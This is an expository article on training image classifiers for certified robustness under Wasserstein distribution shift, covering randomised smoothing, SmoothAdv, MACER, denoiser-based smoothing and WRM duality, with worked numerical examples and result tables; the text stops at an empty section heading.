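# Training against Wasserstein distribution shift to enlarge the range of certified accuracy

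## What a guarantee under distribution shift says, and what it means to widen it

Training against Wasserstein distribution shift produces a classifier whose accuracy has a provable lower limit even when the data differ from the training data by up to a stated amount. A classifier is a function that maps an input, typically an image, to one label from a fixed list. The method belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the study of decisions made with only rough knowledge of the relevant probability distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning researchers took up DRO much later, largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model misclassify them.

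### Average loss and shifted data

Ordinary training picks the model's parameters θ to make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Here P is the distribution that the data come from, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the prediction for input x misses the true label y. P is unknown, so in practice the developer averages the loss over a training sample, then measures accuracy on a held-out test set from the same source. That measurement is a sound estimate of accuracy on P, but it gives no guarantee for another distribution Q without a known relation between Q and P, and between the model's behaviour on the two.

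The change from P to Q is a distribution shift, and it can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which deep networks learned to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest radiographs. They predicted well on held-out data but lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where a coincidence that had helped them no longer held. The paper also explains why more testing of the same kind would not have helped. If one model reads a genuine sign of disease, another reads a proxy such as how the patient was positioned, and the two features agree in every population available for testing, then the models make identical predictions and no check based on their test records can distinguish them.

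Choosing the model with the highest average score does not solve this problem either. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues at MIT found that the model with the best average can be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting, as reported in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026).

One can collect data from the new setting, if it exists yet. The alternative is to prove something about every distribution close to P, which requires a definition of "close."

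### Wasserstein distance on four points

Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand. A *transport cost* c(z, z′) gives the price of moving one unit of sand from z to z′. A *coupling* is a complete moving plan, which fixes how much sand goes from each origin to each destination so that the first pile ends up in the shape of the second. The distance is the price of the cheapest plan. With a metric d and an exponent p ≥ 1,

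$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,d(z,z')^p\,] \right)^{1/p}$$

where Π(P,Q) is the set of all couplings of P and Q. For p = 1 this is the average distance moved. For p = 2 it is the root of the average squared distance. As p goes to infinity the formula tends to W∞, in which only the longest single move counts and the amount of sand that makes it is irrelevant.

A four-point example shows how W1, W2 and W∞ differ. Let P put a quarter of its mass at each of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose all the mass shifts left by 1, to 0, 2, 4 and 6. The plan that moves each quarter by 1 has an average distance of 1. A plan that instead sends the mass at 1 to 2 and the mass at 3 to 0 has an average distance of 1.5, so it does not attain the infimum. W1, W2 and W∞ all equal 1 for this shift. If only the mass at 7 moves, to 11, the average distance is again 1, so W1 = 1, but W2 = √(16/4)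 = 2 and W∞ = 4.

Suppose all four inputs have the true class "positive" and a classifier answers "positive" whenever the coordinate is above 0. Its accuracy on P is 100%. An adversary may then replace P with any distribution within distance 1 of it.

- Under W∞ there is a cap of 1 on every input. Only the input at 1 can reach 0, and accuracy falls to 75%.
- Under W1 there is only an average to respect, so the four inputs share a total of 4. The adversary spends 1 on the first input and 3 on the second, ignores the other two, and accuracy falls to 50%.
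- Under W2 the squared moves share a total of 4. The first input costs 1. The second would cost 9, so the adversary can afford to move only a third of its mass (a distribution, unlike a list of images, can split a point), and accuracy falls to about 67%.

Kuhn and colleagues prove that W_p never decreases as p increases, so at equal radius the W1 ball contains the W2 ball, which contains the W∞ ball. A guarantee at radius 1 in W1 is therefore much stronger than one at radius 1 in W∞, and the two radii should never be listed in the same column of a table.

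Real networks show the same gap. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks on single images. When no pixel could change by more than 8/255, average accuracy under attack was 57.66%. When 8/255 limited only the root-mean-square change across the test set, with each image's change measured at its most altered pixel, average accuracy was 45.46%. The second attack makes small changes to images already near a decision boundary, which leaves room under the limit for larger changes to images further away.

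Older work on DRO often measured closeness with a divergence instead, most commonly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio Q(z)/P(z) under Q. If the four points move left by either 0.01 or 1,000, the new distribution shares no point with the old one, so the KL divergence is infinite in both cases. Total variation, the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, is at its maximum of 1 in both cases. Once the distributions do not overlap, neither measure depends on how far apart the points are. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) reject both measures for this reason in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

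The trouble is worse when P is a finite training sample. As *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, a KL-type ball excludes every distribution that puts mass where the reference has none. The distributions in such a ball can reweight the images in the sample but cannot include new ones. This is a reasonable model of some shifts, such as a clinic seeing the same kinds of patients in different proportions, but it cannot describe the shift caused by a new camera.

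### The ambiguity set, the objective and the certificate

The *ambiguity set* is the collection of distributions that a model has to cope with. Here it is a Wasserstein ball, all Q with W(P,Q) ≤ ρ, and ρ is the *shift radius*. DRO replaces the average loss by the worst average loss in that set:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, W(P,Q)\le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

The radius ρ interpolates between two older methods. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes, at ρ = 0 the set contains only the training sample's own distribution and the problem is ordinary training. Once ρ reaches the largest distance between any two possible inputs, the set includes distributions that put all their mass on any one input, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation against the single worst case. The objective also depends on the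 exponent. With W∞, it becomes standard adversarial training, which moves each training input to the worst point within a fixed distance; *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves the equivalence for a transport distance that acts like W∞ on inputs and forbids any movement between labels. With W1 or W2, the supremum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a duality theorem reduces it to one perturbation problem per training input.

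*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) typically uses squared distance as the cost without taking the square root of the result, so its radius ρ limits the square of the W2 distance. For example, ρ = 4 corresponds to a W2 distance of 2.

The other convention, used by Sinha and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues, is to assign an infinite cost to moving mass from one label to another, so that an attack can alter a picture of a cat but cannot relabel it as a dog. As a side effect, any change in class proportions puts Q at infinite distance. For example, if one patient in ten is ill at one hospital and one in five at another, the second hospital's distribution lies outside every ball around the first's, however similar the images look.

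A *distributional certificate* is a proved lower bound on accuracy, or upper bound on loss, that holds for every distribution in the ambiguity set. Training against the worst case does not by itself provide one. The simplest certificate needs only a limit on how sharply the loss can change. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, and the optimal W1 plan from P to Q moves points by at most ρ on average, then the average loss rises by at most Lρ. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a version of this bound from a verified limit on the model's sensitivity. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs may change but the probability of each label given an input does not.

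A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. Bai and colleagues ran a second attack on the same RobustBench models within the same W2 ball, changing only the loss that guided it. Average accuracy was 79.00% under this attack and 45.46% under the stronger one, so the weaker attack alone would have made the models look nearly twice as robust as the stronger one did.

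The *certified accuracy curve* plots guaranteed accuracy against ρ. Kumar and colleagues present their results this way, writing ε for ρ. The curve starts at or below the accuracy on P and never rises, because a larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one. For the four-point classifier under W1, the exact curve passes through 75% at ρ = 0.25, 50% at ρ = 1, and 25% at ρ = 2.25, and reaches zero at ρ = 4.

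The *accuracy floor* is the lowest accuracy that a user of the classifier would accept. The *certified shift radius* at that floor is the largest ρ at which the curve is still on or above it. This radius is 1 for a floor of 50%, but only 0.25 for a floor of 75%. When two models' curves cross, which model has the larger radius depends on the floor, so a claim that a method "extends the certified range" is incomplete without a stated floor.

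### Three ways to widen the range

The certified shift radius can grow for three quite different reasons, and papers do not always keep them apart.

**A better model can widen the guarantee.** Moving the four-point classifier's threshold from 0 to −1 puts the inputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 away from the boundary, which raises the certified shift radius at a floor of 50% from 1 to (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5. Worst-case accuracy itself has improved, but any truly negative inputs between −1 and 0 are now misclassified.

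A tighter proof can widen the guarantee for the same model. For the earlier classifier with its threshold at 0, a proof might use only the fact that no input lies closer than 1 to the boundary. Any misclassified mass must then have moved at least 1, so at radius ρ the misclassified share is at most ρ. This bound is correct, but it certifies at least 50% accuracy only up to ρ = 0.5. The exact calculation certifies the same classifier up to ρ = 1, which gives users more information but does not make them safer.

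One approach is to choose a transport cost that counts the expected shifts as small. Kumar and colleagues do this to certify image classifiers against changes of colour. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue intensities by powers of two and rescales the result, and the transport cost is the length of the shortest vector of exponents that turns one image into the other. Doubling red and halving green costs at most √2, however many pixels the image has, while the straight-line distance between the two images in pixel space would be very large. A radius that was useless in pixel distance therefore becomes useful under this cost. But any change that a colour shift cannot produce now has infinite cost, so a slightly blurred image typically falls outside the ball at every radius. The new ball is a different set of distributions, chosen to fit the expected shift, and its radius is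 not comparable with the old one.

The subject here is mainly how training can produce a better model. In practice, a better model is harder to distinguish from a tighter certificate than in the four-point example. Most certificates for neural networks are loose, so a training method may raise the certified curve partly by making the network easier to prove things about, while improving its true worst case less. Telling the two effects apart requires an attack as well as a proof, because the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

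For single inputs, training methods such as SmoothAdv and MACER already enlarge the distance within which a classifier's prediction provably cannot change. The question here is whether training can do the same for a whole distribution. Kumar and colleagues remark that robust training could strengthen their distributional certificate too, but they trained the classifiers that they certified against colour changes on randomly transformed images, not worst-case ones. The four-point example already suggests one difficulty. Doubling the distance from the input at 7 to the boundary would double the certified radius around that input but leave the W1 guarantee at a floor of 50% unchanged, because the adversary would not have moved that input anyway.

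## How SmoothAdv and MACER enlarge the certified radius around single inputs

SmoothAdv and MACER train networks for randomised smoothing, a technique that turns any classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the technique its standard form. Earlier work had proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii.

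### Randomised smoothing and its radius

Take a base classifier f, usually a neural network. To classify an image x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, let f label the noisy copy, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever label comes up most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

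Write p_A for the probability of the winning label and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer at every input closer to x than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Distance is the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between images, with pixel intensities scaled to run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.73. A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 intensity levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

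*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SmoothAdv, gives a short proof of the formula. Moving x by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label a given share of the original copies "cat", the one whose share falls the most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and its Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by exactly ‖δ‖/σ. In the example, the cat's score starts 2.93 above the dog's. The cat's score falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ and the dog's rises by at most the same amount, so the two cannot be equal until 2‖δ‖/σ = 2.93, which again gives ‖δ‖ = 0.73.

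Cohen and colleagues also show that the formula is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B at x but makes g switch its answer, so a proof that uses only these two probabilities cannot certify a larger ball.

The theorem "assumes nothing about f", so it holds for a network of any size or design, trained in any way. At a fixed σ, training can therefore enlarge the radius only by changing the two probabilities. For example, at σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16 if all the remaining votes go to the runner-up.

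Ordinary training leaves p_A low because images with moderate noise look very different from the clean photographs the network was trained on. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy copies, with the same σ they later used for certification. This method, called *Gaussian training*, is the baseline for everything that follows.

A larger σ can increase the certified radius, because the radius formula has σ as a factor, but the added noise also hides more of the object. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Gaussian training with σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy. With this σ, 49% of test images were classified correctly with a radius of at least 0.5, and none reached 1.0. With σ = 1.0, 12% of images reached a radius of 3.0, but accuracy fell to 44%.

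### What sampling adds and takes away

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a two-round procedure called CERTIFY. The first round runs 100 noisy copies of the image through f to guess the winning label. The second runs 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that label, and computes a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. CERTIFY sets the runner-up's probability p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It abstains if the lower bound is at or below one half.

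If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63, compared with 0.73 from the exact probabilities. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption about p_B rather than from sampling.

That assumption reduces the certified radius more when the votes spread over many labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short formula certifies nothing once p_A drops to one half, while the full formula still can. For example, with p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.10 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29.

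Sampling also limits how large the certified radius can be. Even if the network gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.5, no image can have a certified radius above about 1.9, however good the network. Certified accuracy falls abruptly to zero at that radius, which Kung and Chen (2024) call the truncation effect in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*.

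### SmoothAdv: attack the average

SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier g, because the certificate applies to g and the images that fool g often differ from those that fool the base network f. Salman and colleagues also tried attacking f, adding noise to the altered images and training on those, but the resulting models had noticeably lower certified accuracy than those trained with SmoothAdv.

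SmoothAdv therefore attacks the smoothed classifier. Since g counts votes, a small change to the image usually leaves its output exactly the same and gives an attacker no direction to follow. So the attack works on probabilities. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the true label y. SmoothAdv looks for the image within an attack radius r of x (the paper writes ε) that maximises

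$$-\log \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[F_y(x'+\eta)]$$

Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried an attack with the logarithm and the average in the other order:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[-\log F_y(x'+\eta)]$$

The two objectives can favour different images. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker is choosing between two candidate images. For the first, the network gives the true label a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy. For the second, it gives 0.99 on 80% of copies and one in a million on the rest. The average probability of the true label is 0.4 for the first image and 0.79 for the second, so the smoothed classifier gets only the first wrong. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.92 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so an attacker maximising it would choose the first. The average of the losses is 0.92 and 2.77, so an attacker maximising that would choose the second, because the confident mistakes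 on 20% of copies dominate the average. Cohen and colleagues had found their version, which averages the losses, ineffective as an attack.

For each training image, the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw m noise vectors, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Start from the clean image and take T gradient steps (2 to 10 on CIFAR-10) that increase the negative logarithm of the average of the m outputs. If a step leaves the ball of radius r, return to the nearest point inside it. Use the same noise vectors at every step.
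3. Add the same m noise vectors to the altered image, and update the network on the m noisy copies with the original label.

The steps describe the version that uses projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Salman and colleagues also used a second attack, DDN, which searches for the closest image that the classifier gets wrong. With either attack, the attack radius is zero for the first pass through the data and grows over the next several.

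With m = 1, there is only one output to average, so taking the logarithm before or after averaging gives the same computed gradient. This removes the distinction that motivates SmoothAdv. Salman and colleagues used m = 1 for all their ImageNet models. At this setting, the method attacks a noisy copy of the image and trains on the result, which was enough to produce large gains. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, models trained with larger m tended to have higher certified accuracy.

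This search is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because gradient steps can miss it and the gradient estimate from a handful of noise vectors is biased. The certificate is still valid because CERTIFY runs on the fixed network after training, and Cohen's theorem holds whatever the network's weights are. A poor attack during training lowers p_A and so shrinks the certified radii, but the radii are still correct.

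Salman and colleagues compared their best model at each radius with the best from Gaussian training, using the same network designs. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 61% to 73% at a radius of 0.25, from 43% to 58% at 0.5, from 22% to 38% at 1.0 and from 4% to 16% at 2.25. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. No single classifier achieves all these figures, because the best model at each radius has its own σ and attack radius. Unlabelled images and pre-training on ImageNet improved the CIFAR-10 results further, mostly at small radii. Together they raised certified accuracy at 0.25 from 73% to 81%.

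At least on CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv makes the network harder to fool, not just easier to certify. Salman and colleagues attacked the Gaussian-trained models and found that their accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv models. A model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so it must be higher for the SmoothAdv models.

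The attack radius r affects how the gains are distributed across certified radii. In one series of CIFAR-10 models with σ = 0.5, increasing r from 0.25 to 2.0 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 64% to 47% but raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 from 10% to 23%.

### MACER: put the radius in the loss

Cohen and colleagues suspected that training the network to maximise certified accuracy at a chosen radius might work better. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), short for "maximising the certified radius", comes close to doing this without using adversarial attacks in training.

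They begin with the ways in which a smoothed classifier can fail at a target radius r. Let CR(x, y) be the per-point certified radius, counted as zero if the classifier mislabels x. Then

$$\mathbf{1}\{CR(x,y) < r\} = \mathbf{1}\{g(x)\neq y\} + \mathbf{1}\{g(x)=y,\; CR(x,y)<r\}$$

where **1**{·} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term on the right is a classification error. The second is a robustness error, where the answer is right but its radius is too small. Both terms jump between 0 and 1, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly, and MACER puts a smoother quantity above each. For the classification error Zhai and colleagues use cross-entropy, the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For the robustness error they use a *hinge loss*, which charges in proportion to how far the radius falls short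 of a threshold and charges nothing beyond it.

The radius still depends on a vote count. A tiny change in the network's weights usually changes none of the sampled votes, so the gradient is zero. MACER therefore averages the network's probabilities over the noisy copies instead of its votes, which the paper calls soft randomised smoothing. The same radius formula holds for these averages. Increasing a parameter β makes the probabilities sharper and closer to votes. Zhai and colleagues use the soft version only for training, and their reported radii come from Cohen's code, which counts votes.

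Another problem with maximising the radius is that Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1. Its slope is about 6 at p = 0.9, about 300 at p = 0.999 and about 2,500 at p = 0.9999, so the images that the network already handles best would produce the largest gradients, and training would become unstable. The hinge prevents this by switching the term off once the radius passes the threshold, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the slope then stays bounded.

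The complete loss for one image is

$$-\log \hat z_y(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\,\max\{h-\hat\xi(x,y),\,0\}\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{soft prediction is correct}\}$$

$$\hat\xi(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}(\hat z_y(x))-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{c\neq y}\hat z_c(x)\Big)$$

Here ẑ is the network's average output over k noisy copies, λ is the weight on robustness, and h is the hinge threshold (γ in the paper). The soft radius is σξ̂/2. On CIFAR-10, MACER used k = 16, β = 16 and h = 8, with λ = 12 for σ = 0.25 and λ = 4 for σ = 0.5. Setting k = 1 and λ = 0 recovers Gaussian training.

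With a threshold of 8, enlarging the radius lowers the loss until the radius reaches 4σ, slightly more than the 3.8σ that CERTIFY can ever report. Training therefore pushes the network to enlarge the radius of nearly every image it classifies correctly. For the cat from earlier, with an average probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", σ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the robustness term is 5.07 and the classification term is only 0.11. A misclassified image contributes only its classification term, since it has no radius to enlarge.

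MACER needs no inner loop of attack steps, so each pass through the training data is much faster than SmoothAdv's. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and one P100 GPU, a pass took 504 seconds, compared with 1,990 for SmoothAdv and 31 for Gaussian training. The difference in total time is smaller because Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for 440 passes and SmoothAdv for 150. MACER took 61.6 hours, SmoothAdv 82.9 and Gaussian training 1.3. When they stopped MACER after 150 passes, it trained about four times as fast as SmoothAdv and performed comparably. On ImageNet, with four GPUs, the totals were 117.9 hours for MACER and 193.1 for SmoothAdv.

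### The three methods at one noise level

Zhai and colleagues certified all three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for each radius at σ = 0.5. The row for radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Radius | Gaussian (Cohen and colleagues) | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 50 | 66 |
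| 0.25 | 54 | 46 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 41 | 44 | 53 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 1.00 | 23 | 38 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 33 | 29 |
| 1.50 | 9 | 29 | 19 |
| 1.75 | 4 | 23 | 12 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACR | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.726 |

The last row is the *average certified radius* (ACR), the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. ACR is a convenient summary, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that it mainly rewards gains on easy images.

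MACER matches or beats Gaussian training at every radius in the table, including radius 0, where the images are unaltered. SmoothAdv is 15 points less accurate than Gaussian training on unaltered images, is still less accurate at 0.25, and is more accurate only from 0.50 onward. MACER and SmoothAdv are equally accurate at a radius of 1.00. For a user who needs 50% accuracy, MACER provides it up to a radius of 0.50 and Gaussian training up to 0.25, but SmoothAdv only at radius 0. For a user who needs only 30%, SmoothAdv is the best choice because it maintains that level up to 1.25, compared with 1.00 for MACER and 0.75 for Gaussian training.

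The SmoothAdv column shows the model with the highest ACR for each σ, which Zhai and colleagues chose from the hundreds that Salman and colleagues released. This choice favours models that are strong at large radii. A milder SmoothAdv model with the same σ, an attack radius of 0.5 and one noise sample per image certifies 62% at radius 0, 48% at 0.50, 29% at 1.00 and 14% at 1.75. It avoids most of the loss on unaltered images, although MACER is still ahead except at the largest radii. The 15-point loss is therefore specific to one setting of SmoothAdv, and raising MACER's λ produces a similar trade-off.

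### Training for smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Cohen's certificate is still the standard. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) uses it with plain Gaussian training as its smoothing baseline on CIFAR-10; the main change is the number of noisy copies, which is 10,000. Methods for training a single network have improved more slowly since MACER. Sun, Mao and colleagues retrained several of them at σ = 0.5 and measured ACRs of 0.56 for Gaussian training, 0.68 for SmoothAdv and 0.76 for CAT-RS, a 2023 method that treats easy and hard images differently. Their Gaussian baseline is well above the 0.491 in the table, so ACRs from different papers are hard to compare.

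The larger change has been to put a denoiser in front of the classifier. Diffusion models generate images by predicting the noise in a noisy image. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues showed that a ready-made diffusion model can clean each noisy copy in a single step before an ordinary classifier labels it. Cohen's theorem applies to any base classifier, so it also applies to the denoiser and classifier combined.

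But the denoiser can misjudge the noise. The cleaned image then differs from the original by σ times the error (for noise in units of σ), and the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, treat this as a distribution shift inside the classifier and train against its worst cases. For each training image, they draw noise, alter it by one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. Altering the noise also alters the noisy image, so this is close to SmoothAdv's attack with a single noise sample, carried out through the denoiser.

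They report these certified accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier design for every method. Each entry is the best over several values of σ, and the rows for earlier methods use figures from the original papers.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
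| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

SmoothAdv, by then six years old, still leads at a radius of 0.25. The 0.6-point difference between it and the new method at 0.50 is within sampling error, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 test images, so each of their figures has a standard error of about two points. The new method's lead at 1.00 is more convincing.

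On ImageNet, the same method certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68% after fine-tuning on random noise and 62% with no fine-tuning. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 29%, 22% and 13%. The test used 100 images, so a six-point difference is six images. The ordering is the same at every reported radius, which is some reassurance, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Adversarial training explains only part of the improvement over SmoothAdv's 56% in 2019. The pipeline reached 62% without fine-tuning, using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a much stronger pre-trained classifier than the 50-layer network that Salman and colleagues used.

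Others have changed σ instead of the network. Images far from a decision boundary can tolerate more noise than images close to one, so a single σ suits few images well. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, chose the σ that maximised each image's radius, and improved existing Gaussian, SmoothAdv and MACER models without retraining them. But Cohen's proof requires the same σ throughout the certified ball, and a neighbouring image with its own σ may get a different label. Alfarra and colleagues fixed this by storing every earlier prediction with its ball and adjusting new predictions to agree, which makes the classifier's output depend on earlier inputs.

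*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the memory. The paper proves that σ has to be constant only within the ball being certified, and it trains a second smoothed classifier whose classes are values of σ. That classifier's certificate gives a distance R_σ within which the choice of σ cannot change. If the main classifier has certified radius R_c at that σ, the pair is certified up to the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

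On ImageNet, the dual system certified inputs at a larger radius than a denoised classifier with σ fixed at 0.5, but its certified accuracy was a few points lower at smaller radii. The denoised classifier certified 64.4% at a radius of 0.5, 52.4% at 1.0, 34.8% at 1.5 and nothing at 2.0. The dual system, with a fine-tuned classifier, certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at the same radii.

Sampling still takes up most of the computation in certification. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Both methods rely more heavily on assumptions. A radius from a linear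 approximation depends on how closely the approximation matches the network. *RRISE* turns its predictions into radii by conformal calibration, which measures the predictor's errors on a held-out sample and allows for errors of that size on new inputs. This normally requires the new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out sample, whereas Cohen's guarantee for an image holds regardless of where the image came from.

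## Training against a Wasserstein ball by pricing each perturbation

SmoothAdv gives every training image the same attack radius, but in a W1 or W2 ball all the images share one budget. A direct attack would have to divide that budget over the whole training set again each time the network's weights changed. Sinha and colleagues' training method, WRM, avoids this by subtracting a fixed multiple of the transport cost from the adversary's objective. Each image then has its own small optimisation problem, independent of the other images.

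### The duality theorem

Let W_c(P,Q) be the average cost of the cheapest moving plan from P to Q, without taking a root. For every ρ > 0,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)]\Big\}$$

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}$$

The left side is the worst average loss over infinitely many distributions. The right side requires choosing a single number, the *dual price* γ, and finding one perturbed copy of each example z₀. The quantity φ_γ is the highest value the adversary can reach for the loss minus γ times the cost of perturbing z₀.

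Half of the proof is short. Suppose Q lies in the ball, and a plan moves some mass from z₀ to z. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss at z is at most φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀). Averaging over the plan shows that the expected loss under Q is at most the average of φ_γ plus γρ. This bound holds for every γ.

The other half is that some γ gives equality. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves this by treating the worst-case loss as a function of ρ. The function is concave because, if Q₁ and Q₂ have transport costs ρ₁ and ρ₂, an equal mixture of them has a transport cost of at most the average of ρ₁ and ρ₂, and its loss is the average of their losses. A concave curve is the lower edge of the straight lines that touch it from above, and the line with slope γ has height E[φ_γ] at ρ = 0. The best γ at a given radius is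 therefore the slope of the curve there, which is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with ρ.

The four-point classifier, whose inputs lie 1, 3, 5 and 7 from the decision boundary, is a convenient check under W1. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. At γ = 1/4, pushing an input at distance d across the boundary adds 1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of d/4, so the adversary moves only the inputs at 1 and 3. The four values of φ_γ are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, which average 1/4. Adding γρ = 1/4 for ρ = 1 gives a worst-case error of 50%, the same as the direct calculation, without having to divide a budget among the inputs. Any γ between 1/5 and 1/3 gives the same answer, because the worst-case error curve has a corner at ρ = 1, where its slope drops from 1/3 to 1/5.

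Sinha and colleagues take the theorem from Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016). The version by Zhang and colleagues needs only a mild technical condition and covers discontinuous losses, such as the zero-one loss in the example. They also show why the formula excludes ρ = 0. If all the data are at the point 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, the worst-case loss is 0 when ρ = 0 and 1 for any ρ > 0.

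*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) notes that the theorem is useful only if one can compute the average of φ_γ. This average is hard to compute for a neural network.

### A loss with a constant slope

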